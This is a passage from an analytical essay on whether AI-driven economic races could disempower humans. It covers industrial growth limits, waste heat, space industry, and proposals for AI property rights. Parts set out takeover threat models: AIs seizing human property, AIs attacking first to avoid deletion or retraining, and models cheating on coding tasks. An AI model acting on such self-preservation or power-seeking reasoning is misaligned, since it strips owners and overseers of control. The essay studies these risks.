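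Christiano's owner loses a few percent of their share per doubling and remains very rich, because a small disadvantage causes only a slow loss when growth is proportional. In an elimination contest, the same disadvantage can determine who still exists a week later, so Team B can lose everything by finishing slightly behind.

The critic asked why both teams couldn't survive. He then proposed a version in which B starts at a random point between three months behind A and three months ahead. He argued that if alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power exactly as A's does, while deferring to its humans about how to use the resources in the long run and spending a tiny fraction of them on keeping those humans alive. B would then have almost a 50 percent chance of winning.

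If alignment isn't solved, B might spend a month on safety work that has a 50 percent chance of succeeding. B would win the race only if it started more than a month ahead (a probability of 2/6), and it would stay in control in half of those cases. Its chance of a good outcome would be 1/6, a third of what it was before. The critic attributed this loss to the difficulty of aligning AI, and noted that in this version team A's humans didn't care about retaining control.

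The same set-up can show how much keeping people alive would lower a group's chance of winning a race. In an economy that doubles every year, a group that ends up 1 percent behind because it fed everyone is about five days behind. Against one rival, with a random lead of up to three months either way, that delay lowers its chance of winning from 50 percent to about 47 percent. Suppose instead that a thousand teams are at random points in the same six-month range, half of them are delayed by five days because they fed everyone, and only the leader survives. The chance that the survivor is one of the delayed teams falls below one in a million, because the leaders are only hours apart. So even a very small delay could be decisive if the field were crowded and every contest eliminated everyone but the leader.

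That condition is hard to meet, because in most markets the second-best company stays in business, and few governments can destroy their rivals. Competitors can also join forces against whoever is about to win, a possibility Beren Millidge raised in a December 2025 keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop. A coalition could protect its slower members from a single aggressor, but it would do little about a pressure that pushes all its members in the same direction.

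### Survival and control

Team B's handicap in the original model comes from keeping its humans in charge, and the model doesn't include the expense of keeping them alive. If B let its AI make every decision but went on feeding its people, it would have almost no disadvantage against A. Keeping humans in control can therefore be a large disadvantage even if keeping them alive is a negligible one. Christiano's savings example measures spending, so we can't use it to estimate how much a company loses by waiting for its board.

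The defender thought a company that kept waiting for human decisions would lose a great deal. He wrote that once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, taking hours or weeks to get an informed human decision will be "organizational suicide." Another participant compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One spends half on a human employee and half on five AI workers, while the other spends it all on ten AI workers. The participant argued that investors would prefer the second company, which could cut its prices and drive the first out of business.

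The example shows why the person would lose a job, but the second company can still have human shareholders and pay them dividends. In his talk, Carlsmith distinguishes labor from the values that direct it and from what those values protect. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, for example, the guard supplies the labor and the parents supply the values. Carlsmith expects human labor to be hopelessly uncompetitive with advanced AI, but he doesn't think it follows that human values will be. The critic in the 2025 debate made much the same point about companies. He was content for AI to make the decisions and thought what mattered was who "ultimately gets to spend the profits."

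How much a company loses by keeping people in control depends on how much they want to control. If people had to approve every transaction, the company would be ruined in a fast market. But it should lose very little by letting its owners keep the final say over what the profits are for, provided that the AI reliably carries out their wishes.

The defender doubted that people could rely on it. He expected strong evidence that a system is aligned to remain extremely expensive, even if the system really is aligned, so teams that skipped the checks would win. He also imagined an AI telling its owners that it could build a successor that would keep them competitive but had only a 90 percent chance of being aligned. Owners afraid of losing might accept. If they accepted seven such offers in a row, each with an independent 10 percent risk, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about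 48 percent.

The critic thought that safety would put a team at a major competitive disadvantage only once, while it built the first AI that tries to keep people in power. That AI could then work on aligning its own successors, although it might fail. He identified this as a central disagreement, because the defender seemed to expect the disadvantage to continue. If the critic is right, a team that survives the early race can keep control with little further disadvantage, whereas on the defender's view every new generation of AI gives the less careful team another chance to win.

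Suppose team A wins under the defender's assumptions. Its AI now has no rival, and feeding A's humans would take a negligible part of its resources. An AI that understood why the humans had asked for power would feed them and let them decide what to do next, but one that wanted only to make the team more powerful might not, and the humans could no longer force it to.

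## How much industry would make the Earth unlivable, and is space a cheaper place for it?

Feeding everyone would cost a growing economy very little, but people also need farmland, fresh water and a climate they can survive in. How much industry would give up by sparing these depends on how large it grows and where else it could go. Critch gave no figures for either, but physics sets some limits.

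### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it first drives a motor, lights a room or runs a computer. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) estimates how much of this heat an Earth-like planet could take before it stopped supporting life.

Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at 1,360 watts per square meter, which averages to 340 over the whole globe. The Earth reflects about 30 percent of that and absorbs the rest, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts in total. Human energy use is therefore about 0.017 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* gives nearly the same figures, 23 terawatts for human energy use and 120,000 for absorbed sunlight.

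For waste heat to reach 1 percent of absorbed sunlight, energy use would have to grow about 60-fold. That would take 138 years at 3 percent growth a year, or just under six years if energy use doubled every year. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) found that world energy use grew by 2.07 percent a year between 1965 and 2020. At that rate, waste heat would reach the 1 percent mark in about 200 years. The paper also found that economic output per unit of energy rose by 1.2 percent a year, so incomes could keep growing slowly even if energy use stopped growing. An economy that spends most of its output on building more machines would probably need its energy use to grow much faster than 2 percent a year.

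A planet that receives extra heat warms until it radiates as much as it takes in. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If the extra heat is a fraction *x* of absorbed sunlight, a planet at 288 kelvins (15°C) warms by 288 × ((1 + *x*)^(1/4) − 1) degrees. At 1 percent, the warming is about 0.7°C.

This formula, which Balbi and Lingam use, probably gives too low a figure because it leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapor in warmer air. In their comparison for the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36°C of warming, while climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. As a rougher check, waste heat at the 1 percent mark is about 2.4 watts per square meter, a little less than the 2.7 watts that human greenhouse gases now add. If the climate responds to waste heat as scientists expect it to respond to carbon dioxide, the eventual warming would be closer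 to 2°C.

Balbi and Lingam consider three higher levels of warming. At 6°C, some ecological models show biodiversity collapsing worldwide. At 12°C, heat stress could make large regions unlivable for humans and other placental mammals. At about 42°C, the planet could enter a "moist greenhouse" state and lose much of its water. Their formula implies the following:

| Warming | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Energy use compared with today | Years at 3% growth | Years if use doubles annually |
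|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7°C | 1% | 60 times | 138 | 6 |
| 6°C | 9% | 510 times | 211 | 9 |
| 12°C | 18% | 1,050 times | 235 | 10 |
| 42°C | 72% | 4,300 times | 283 | 12 |

Detailed climate models suggest that the worst outcome would take less heat than this. Abbot and Malani cite models in which 10 to just over 21 percent more sunlight sets off a runaway greenhouse, with surface temperatures near the boiling point of water. If waste heat acts like sunlight, the threshold is roughly 600 to 1,250 times today's energy use. The models differ by a factor of two, a gap that an industry doubling every year would cover in one year.

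The planet would eventually settle at these temperatures. Oceans warm slowly, so an industry growing that fast might double once or twice more before people felt the effects of its present size. Shading the Earth from the Sun would help for a while, but after twelve or thirteen doublings the waste heat would equal all the sunlight the Earth now absorbs.

Solar panels run on sunlight that would have arrived anyway, but they still add heat because they are dark and absorb light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that an ideal panel, perfectly black and efficient, adds about 0.3 watts of heat for each watt it supplies. A real panel with 20 percent efficiency, on ground that used to reflect 30 percent of the light, adds about 1.5 watts for each watt of electricity. A nuclear plant releases about 3. Switching from nuclear to solar power would therefore delay the heat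 limit by only about one doubling.

### Oxygen

The 2021 story ends with atmospheric oxygen running out, which ordinary industry could not cause. The atmosphere contains about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of oxygen. Burning 12 kilograms of carbon uses 32 kilograms of oxygen, so using up all the oxygen would take about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ kilograms of carbon. Known reserves of coal, oil and gas contain about 1 to 2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon. Burning all of them would use less than 1 percent of the oxygen, even counting what combines with the hydrogen in the fuel.

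People would die well before the oxygen was gone, but the claim still fails because burning carbon would make the Earth unlivable in other ways first. Each molecule of oxygen that burns carbon becomes a molecule of carbon dioxide. By the time oxygen had fallen from 21 percent of the air to 16 percent, carbon dioxide would be near 5 percent if it all stayed in the air, which is more than a hundred times its present level and dangerous to breathe. The climate would become unlivable long before that. Burning 4.5 × 10¹⁷ kilograms of carbon within ten years would also release heat equal to about 40 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs over the same period.

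If every forest died and rotted along with the carbon in the soil, the decay would also use less than 1 percent of the oxygen in the air. Rusting iron takes up oxygen too, but this mostly replaces the oxygen that smelting removed from the ore. Machines could still remove oxygen from the air deliberately, for instance by chemically binding it to rock on a planetary scale, but the story includes no reason for a company to do this.

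Critch and Tsimerman's 2025 scenario includes pollution in some regions that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines, and the loss of farmland to solar panels. Both are more plausible threats than a loss of oxygen, which the scenario leaves out.

### Which harms would come first

Toxic releases and water shortages would probably become serious before heat does, because they can ruin a region while industry is still far too small to heat the planet. Industry and power plants withdraw very roughly 800 cubic kilometers of fresh water a year, and the world's rivers carry about 40,000. At 60 times today's scale, industry using today's methods would need more water than all the rivers carry. Factories can recycle water, use seawater for cooling, and filter their waste, but these measures cost money, so companies tend to adopt them when someone charges for water or fines polluters.

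Greenhouse gases would be the next problem if fossil fuels power the growth. People now burn about 10¹³ kilograms of fossil carbon a year. If that doubled every year, the known reserves would last seven or eight years. By the usual estimate, burning them would add roughly 1.7 to 3.3°C to existing warming. Billions of people could suffer badly, but much of the planet would probably remain habitable.

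The demand for land depends on where the energy comes from. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) reports that a solar panel at an excellent site on the ground receives an average of roughly 270 to 410 watts per square meter. At 20 percent efficiency, supplying 60 times today's energy would take about 15 to 22 million square kilometers of panels, compared with about 16 million square kilometers of cropland worldwide. The panel area might be half as large, since a watt of electricity can often replace two or more watts of fuel. Companies could also start with deserts, which get more sun than most wheat fields, and the Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometers. But after energy use had doubled nine or ten times from today's level, the panels would need about as much space as all the land on Earth.

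A solar-powered industry would therefore run out of land at about the same size that a nuclear-powered one would make the planet too hot. Either one could starve people sooner if it took farmland while deserts were still empty, but somebody with authority over the land could forbid building there. To make the whole Earth uninhabitable wherever it was built, industry on the surface would need to use several hundred times as much energy as humanity does now.

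### How quickly industry could grow

At historical growth rates, that would take about three centuries. The production web is dangerous sooner because it builds its own workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested its output in copies of itself. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and treated robots and computer chips as products that replace human labor. He found that the economy could double about once a year, or somewhat more slowly with construction delays included.

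The estimate assumes AI that can do the work humans do, but no new technology after that. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. At today's production costs, one that gave up fossil fuels would double closer to every two years. Binder's later calculation, *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, also allowed for changes such as cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, and its central estimate was a doubling time of four to eight months.

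Energy use would lag at first. *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, from the same series, identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. Binder expects electricity generation to double about four years after human-level AI arrives, and again two years later. If total energy use followed that path and then doubled every year, it would reach 60 times today's level after about ten years. If it instead doubled every two years after the first four, it would take about 14 years.

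These estimates assume that nobody holds physical production back, and they extrapolate a long way, from purchasing tables to an economy hundreds of times larger. Mines would have to go deeper, and many of the best factory sites would already be full. Binder argues that such costs do little to slow growth, because mining makes up only about 1 percent of output. Even if growth is five times slower than he estimates, with industry doubling every five years, it would reach the 1 percent heat mark in about 30 years.

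### Room in space

The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of that. An industry that started at today's energy use could double about 44 times before it needed the Sun's entire output, but only about six times before its waste heat on Earth passed the 1 percent mark. Abbot and Malani point out that moving power generation or industry into space could avoid the heat limit even if people stayed on Earth. But energy collected in orbit and beamed down for use on the ground would still warm the planet, as Balbi and Lingam note, so the factories would have to move too.

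An owner who wants the largest possible industry therefore has to expand into space eventually. Critics of the production web doubt that it would end in human extinction, because nearly all the room for growth is in space and sparing the Earth would give up almost none of it. But this argument assumes that industry has already left the Earth, and leaving is expensive.

Data centers are a good test because computing may be the easiest industry to move to space. It needs sunlight and chips, and it only has to send data back to Earth. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for satellites carrying its AI chips. SpaceX applied in January 2026 to launch up to a million data-center satellites, and the US government approved the application on November 25, 2026, according to Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026).

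The license for SpaceX's network, Starmind, sets slow deadlines. *SpaceX获首张“太空数据中心许可证”，马斯克太空算力愿景更近了* (胡, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that SpaceX must begin deployment by November 2033 and reach a tenth of the total by November 2035 and half by November 2038. The company plans to launch the first satellites in late 2027, each normally supplying 120 kilowatts of computing. A million of them would use 120 gigawatts, which is a great deal of computing but only about 0.6 percent of the energy humanity uses now, and one ten-thousandth of what industry would use at the 1 percent heat mark.

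Launch is the main expense. Parrack and Moorhouse put the present price at roughly $1,500 per kilogram. They estimate solar power in orbit would match the cost of off-grid power on the ground if launch fell to about $250 per kilogram, and would be cheaper than any current source on Earth at about $50. A panel in the right orbit yields three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on the ground, because it is in sunlight almost all the time. They expect cooling to make up only 2 to 5 percent of total costs. That assumes radiators that shed at least 13 times as much heat per kilogram as those on the International Space Station, which nobody has deployed at the necessary scale. Nobody would replace failed chips, so operators might need to launch almost 40 percent more supporting hardware over five years.

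On those assumptions, and if AI does not transform the economy first, Parrack and Moorhouse think orbital data centers are unlikely to matter much before 2030 but could house much of the new computing capacity built during the 2030s. Their forecast depends on SpaceX's large rocket, Starship, becoming as reusable as the company's smaller Falcon. In November 2026 SpaceX recovered Starship's upper stage for the first time, but not the booster.

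Other estimates are less favorable. Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* put the cost, excluding chips, at about $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, mostly because of the rocket. Google's head of data-center energy said that data centers in space could cost up to 100 times as much as those on Earth, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX says its goal requires thousands of launches a year, but Canales counts about 145 approved or cleared, for a rocket that has reached orbit twice. Canales used to work at Viasat, a satellite company that filed a petition in the case. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*, reports that Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory thinks physical constraints will keep orbital computing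 from realizing its advantages for a long time.

Heavy industry is much harder to move than computing. The world makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year. Putting that much into orbit at 100 tonnes per launch would take about 50,000 launches a day. Even at $50 per kilogram, it would cost about $95 trillion a year, not far below the output of the world economy. Steelworks in space would have to use ore from the Moon or asteroids, with equipment that could build more of itself there. Nobody has built even a small version of such a plant.

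### Growth on Earth comes first

The early doublings would happen on Earth, because the mines, ports, power lines and factories that would build the first automated factories are all here. In a footnote about how transformative AI would affect their forecast, Parrack and Moorhouse suggest that the pressure to grow during an industrial explosion might be strong enough to favor heavy use of oil and gas on Earth, which would delay the move into space until after a large buildout on the ground.

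A company will build in space when that is cheaper than building on Earth, and the price of building on Earth leaves out most of the damage. By Futurum Group's figures, a data center in orbit costs $58 more per watt than one on the ground. A government could close the gap by charging $58 for every watt of new capacity on Earth, or it could ban construction beyond some limit. Without either, companies wouldn't build in space until launch became cheap, and even then a company that could make money in both places would build in both.

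Moving industry off the planet would become easier as industry grew. A Starship-sized rocket burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift about 100 tonnes of cargo. Launching a year's worth of today's steel production would take about one and a half times all the energy humanity now uses, but only about 5 percent of the energy used by an economy 30 times as large. Waste heat from that larger economy would still equal only about half a percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. For a time, then, industry would be large enough to move much of its growth off the planet but still too small to overheat it. If energy use doubled every year, this period would last roughly four years, from about the fifth doubling to the ninth.

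So the critics are right that a way out exists. But somebody would have to decide, within a few years, that most further growth must happen elsewhere, and then make every large company and country comply. Binder doubts that people could stop an industrial explosion, because an automated economy could start almost anywhere and would make whoever allowed it enormously rich. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, he also discusses why competition makes it hard to keep growth low. Redirecting growth is a smaller demand than stopping it, but it has the same weakness if one country can gain by refusing. Courts and governments might be unable to enforce such a rule even if it were affordable.

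Regulation could also favor keeping industry on the ground. One commenter on *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* argued that it mostly does, because a company building there can choose among many countries, while launches and radio spectrum need licenses that leave it little choice. People may also object to industry overhead. CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* quotes an expert who expects the satellites to be visible from every backyard.

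Redwood Research guesses that keeping humans alive would delay a powerful AI system's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that keeping the Earth livable would cause a delay of "more like a month than a year." Neither figure comes from a detailed model. If an economy doubles every year, a month's delay would leave it about 6 percent smaller than a rival that didn't wait, and a year's delay would leave it half the rival's size. Redwood Research makes an exception for the situation in the production web, where several AI systems race to build industry, can't coordinate, and would each lose a substantial share of their resources by protecting people.

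### A billionth of the Sun's light

The argument that space has enough room for everyone also appears in debates about AI that no human controls. Some people say a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, would not need the Earth because the solar system is so large. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this view in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024).

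Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't give $77 to everyone who asks. He would spend it on something he wanted, and his wealth explains very little about what he wants. Similarly, a superintelligence with no interest in people has no reason to give up even a billionth of the Sun's output for them.

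Trade wouldn't solve the problem either. Two parties can gain by trading even when one is better at making everything, but this doesn't guarantee that the weaker party can earn enough to live on. Yudkowsky's example is horses, which became worth less than their feed once people had cars. Humans could buy the sunlight they need only if they used it to produce something the superintelligence valued more than what it could make from the same light.

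He adds that a superintelligence that did care about people wouldn't need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. Growing their food in fields takes perhaps a hundred times as much, because crops store only about 1 percent of the light they receive, but that is still less than a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

The argument changes a lot if the companies have human owners who can still direct them. Owners want to breathe and eat, so they already have the wish that Yudkowsky says is missing. They also don't have to work to pay for sunlight, since they can spend what their companies make. If Arnault owned and controlled the solar collectors, he would presumably leave the gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, because he lives there too.

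Human ownership does less to protect the rest of the planet. Redwood Research ranks preserving the Earth as more expensive than keeping people alive in shelters, and says an AI that only slightly wanted to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and house people in a shelter. An owner who wanted only to survive could make the same choice and build a sealed home for one family.

The figure of a billionth also assumes an economy that already spans the solar system. While all industry is still on the Earth, sparing the planet means limiting all of it. Suppose one owner stops expanding on the Earth and spends two years getting established in space, while rivals on the ground double in size every year. After two years, the rivals are four times as large, and the first owner still loses the Earth.

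## Would people who no longer work keep what they own?

An owner can pay for food and clean water only while others accept that the money belongs to the owner. Today courts, police and banks make most people accept it. Once AI does all the work, people who own shares or land will add nothing to production, and AI systems may be strong enough to take all their property. The owners would then keep it only if those systems, or the people directing them, had a reason not to take it.

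### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argued that AI systems would have a reason not to rob humans if they owned property themselves. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. Under his proposal, an AI with stable goals could refuse work, earn wages, sign contracts and own land or shares. If it robbed humans, it would endanger the property system that its own savings depended on.

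Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win any war over it. Assadi thinks they don't partly out of goodwill, but mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose what they earn stop working and investing. He also cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and requisitioned crops. He told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so it's unclear from these figures how much of the collapse expropriation caused.

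Assadi treats secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that people follow because they expect everyone else to follow it. Owners can benefit from it without being strong, useful or popular, so he thinks it could protect humans who live entirely on rents and dividends.

Filan doubted that people who no longer work would keep their property, because property rights are valuable for getting people to produce things, and protecting people who produce nothing gains little. AIs could agree that only those who do useful work keep their property. Assadi replied that each AI must expect newer models to make it obsolete one day. An AI saving for that day would have a reason to oppose such a rule, as would anyone who plans to retire.

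Assadi said that even an AI that would never become obsolete might hesitate to take people's property, because the weaker AIs working for it could fear for their own savings and go on strike. Filan pointed out that a strong AI could kill the weaker ones, take their computers and run more copies of itself, an option no human conqueror has had. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first, and that a large economy would probably always need small, cheap models for repetitive jobs.

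The argument is strongest if AI keeps improving long after people have stopped working and older AIs can't upgrade themselves to keep up. Filan found continued progress plausible but suspected that AIs would be easier to upgrade than human brains. If so, an AI could expect to stay useful indefinitely and would have less to fear from a rule that took property only from those who were no longer useful.

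### Property systems without humans

AIs could also replace the present system of property rights. Assadi considers three replacements: property rights for a single superintelligence, for AIs with superhuman powers of coordination, or for AIs only.

A single superintelligence that could do everything by itself would have nobody to reassure, and Assadi accepts that it would have no practical reason not to steal everything. But he thinks it is unlikely to arise. It would probably have to come from a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. Whether that happens depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if the number is above one and fizzles out if it is below one. Assadi thinks there is perhaps a 50 percent chance that the number was above one recently. But developers were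 also adding chips and data then, and an explosion would be too fast for them to add much of either. He puts the probability of an explosion at 5 to 10 percent.

If no such explosion occurs, Assadi expects AIs and people to need each other for a long time, because AI's skills are so uneven. His examples include systems that solve olympiad problems but can't book a flight. AI has already closed many such gaps, and a shorter period of working together would give AIs less time to come to depend on human law.

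AIs with superhuman coordination might rob everyone else together and still trust one another. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties fail to make deals when they have private information or can't commit to keeping their promises. AIs could reduce both problems, for example by jointly building a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one party might hide a back door in it. He adds that large differences in sophistication don't usually lead to robbery. For example, Amazon doesn't seize the cart of a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though he may never understand the legal and software systems Amazon uses.

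That comparison assumes a government that would punish Amazon if it did. Filan also asked why people who expect powerful AI still eat pigs, when by Assadi's logic they should worry about the precedent. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about the precedent, while AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. Assadi added that animals don't respect a rule against killing. The example still shows that a group can treat weaker beings badly for a very long time without its members losing trust in one another.

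In the remaining arrangement, all AIs keep their property and all humans lose theirs. Assadi asks why AIs would divide owners this way. Most ways of dividing the world into two groups don't lead to war, and coalitions could include both humans and AIs. He thinks AIs would be much more likely to unite against humans if the law treated all AIs as slaves, and he mentions the Haitian massacre of 1804, in which former slaves killed the French who remained on the island.

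Filan argued that some AI might attempt robbery even if it is a bad idea for all of them. Suppose each one has a 0.5 percent chance of trying, and the first success makes others more willing. With a hundred independent AIs, the chance that at least one tries is about 39 percent. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and hoped that the other AIs would police the offender.

### What conquerors took

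Assadi argues that strong societies have rarely taken everything from weak ones. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. After the Mongols conquered northern China, their adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the farmers instead of killing them and turning the fields into pasture. But the Mongols spared the farmers because they could tax their work, and that reason would not apply in an AI economy that needed no human labor.

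The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi. They had treaties with the United States, and many took up the kind of farming that President Thomas Jefferson had urged on them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory. The government expelled them anyway, under a policy that President Andrew Jackson had championed. Assadi argues that this was irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises and made later wars more expensive. He may be right about those effects, but Georgia gave Cherokee land to its own citizens by lottery, and the winners could count on the courts to protect their new titles. White Americans did not conclude that their own property would be taken next. People can evidently keep a dependable property system among themselves while robbing a group they regard as outsiders, even one with treaties and a court ruling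 in its favor.

Assadi regards the 19th-century colonization of Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything left the conquerors better off. British settlers and Indigenous Tasmanians fought a brutal war, and the colonial government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died. Assadi attributes the outcome to an enormous gap in technology, the lack of a shared legal system and the absence of any Tasmanian authority to bargain with. His account is partly wrong. Aboriginal Tasmanians, whom he describes as practically extinct, live on the island today, and some of the exiles had negotiated with a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, before they went.

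Assadi concludes from this history that people are in most danger if a separate and much stronger society of AIs confronts them suddenly, and in less danger if many kinds of AI join human institutions gradually. The Tasmanian case fits that conclusion, but the Cherokee case suggests that joining the institutions may not be enough.

### Trading instead of fighting

In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) also propose legal rights for AIs, but their argument relies on the gains from trade between AIs and people. They start from current law, under which a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at will. An AI whose goals differ from the company's has reason to permanently prevent this, and humans have reason to attack first.

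In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with a third of what they would have had if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A promise not to attack wouldn't help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own what they earn and sue under tort law, which covers harm to a person or their property. In their model, a trade is worth only 3 to each side, but after 1,667 trades each side has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

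The calculation assumes that an AI cares as much about later trades as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that an impatient AI would generally just need more trades, but if the AI is impatient enough, no number of trades would be enough. If it values each trade 0.06 percent less than the one before, an endless series is worth exactly 5,000, and an AI any more impatient than that would do better by attacking. An AI that trades once a day could discount the future by about 20 percent a year and still prefer peace, while one that trades once a year would have to be almost perfectly patient. The payoffs are only illustrative, but peace in this model depends on frequent trade. Both sides could also still attack, because each will do so if it expects the other to.

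People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people could still sell their labor because of comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would use $500 of her time, so she saves $200 by paying a slower accountant $300. An AI short of computer chips might likewise hire people to look after its servers so that it could use the chips for something more valuable. If it were short of energy, though, people would compete with it, since they need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein say it would then have an incentive to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark."

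They concede that rights for AIs would bring no lasting safety if human labor became worthless to AIs. Human labor is already worthless to the companies in the production web. Even if people can find work, it may not pay for their food, as in Yudkowsky's example of the horses. Assadi's argument is stronger here because it only requires humans to own things.

Salib and Goldstein also make an argument that doesn't depend on labor. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer some peaceful division of the whole. The same reasoning applies if AIs would win 95 percent of the time. They can expect 76 percent from fighting and humans can expect 4 percent, so both sides gain from any settlement that leaves humans with between 4 and 24 percent. If feeding everyone takes about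 1 percent of world output, people could probably live even on 4 percent. But as the AIs' victory becomes more certain and less destructive, the share they would concede shrinks toward zero.

Both proposals are for AIs that are not aligned with people. Salib and Goldstein assume misalignment in their model, and Assadi agreed with Filan that his own plan would have little point if alignment were certain to last forever. Assadi expects the first capable AIs to be fairly easy to align but thinks later ones may drift from human purposes. The ownership objection assumes AI that serves the owners, so neither proposal is necessary unless that assumption fails.

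AI rights would be expensive insurance against that failure. People would no longer own the AIs, and companies would have to pay them wages that could otherwise go to shareholders. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually. He puts the chance of human extinction, enslavement or something similar at 5 to 10 percent with his plan, and perhaps twice that without it.

### Does property survive without force?

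In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel take it for granted that property will survive full automation. They predict that, without heavy redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the start and saved the most, or to their heirs. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi lists some unstated assumptions behind this forecast, including that others will respect property claims indefinitely, however large they become, and that people will still make sensible investments when AI can outthink them.

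An online critic of such forecasts argued that property has always rested on force. Titles are entries in government databases, and governments and armies have often ignored them. The Aztecs had gold, but the Spanish had better weapons and took it. The critic accepted that AIs might be better off respecting one another's property than fighting, but saw no reason for them to respect humans' property too, just as people don't treat a dog's territorial marks as proof of ownership. An AI might not need force, since it could persuade owners to sign everything away in a legal contract.

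Scott Alexander, replying to the critic, agreed that nobody would keep anything if AI were misaligned. He thinks an aligned AI may well be aligned the way companies are attempting now, by following a written specification in the spirit its authors intended. He expects the specification to resemble a company's instructions to a good remote worker, requiring the AI to serve its users, obey national law and defer to some corporate board. Government officials would join the board once they saw what was at stake. Alexander doubts that developers would have time to replace this approach before AI became superintelligent. Officials would then ask their AI for advice on the transition, and the new order would grow out of the old one, with money and ownership still in place.

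One commenter objected that models which cheat on programming tasks have plainly not absorbed their specifications. Alexander granted that current models are only partly aligned, but said that if people survive, it may be because the present approach eventually worked. Another commenter worried that a whole company might publish a harmless specification and secretly train its AI to serve the company against everyone else. Alexander had argued only that a chief executive would find it hard to do this alone, because the safety staff would have to cooperate or be replaced without anyone raising the alarm.

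Alexander's reply suits the ownership objection better than Assadi's proposal does. Aligned AI that obeys the law would protect a shareholder's ownership even if the AI itself were at no risk. That ownership is then only as secure as the law, and a government that no longer needs its citizens' labor could change the law.

### Living on an index fund

Even if nobody steals anything, an owner could become too poor to buy food. Many people would have nothing to live on from the start. Trammell and Patel report that 42 percent of Americans owned no shares in 2022 and that about a quarter had no wealth or were in debt. Whether an index fund, which holds shares in many companies, would cover its owner's food, land and energy depends largely on how much of the world's income goes to the owners of natural resources. Trammell and Patel put this share at around 5 percent. They presume it would reach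 100 percent once technology stopped improving and solar panels and robot factories filled the world, though that might take a long time.

Suppose the owner spends $15,000 a year of the fund's earnings and reinvests the rest. Food, housing and energy account for $12,000 of that spending, with $2,000 paying for natural resources, such as the land under the home and the farmland that grows the food, and $10,000 paying for things like buildings, farm machinery and power plants. Suppose also that the owners of produced capital, meaning machines, buildings and everything else that people or robots can make more of, now receive 30 percent of all income.

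AI then takes over all the work, and the economy grows tenfold. Wages disappear, so the owners of produced capital receive everything that doesn't go to the owners of natural resources. If the world uses no more land and minerals than before, their price rises in line with the total that everyone pays for them. Assume the other costs stay at $10,000, although automation would probably lower them. The owner's position then looks like this:

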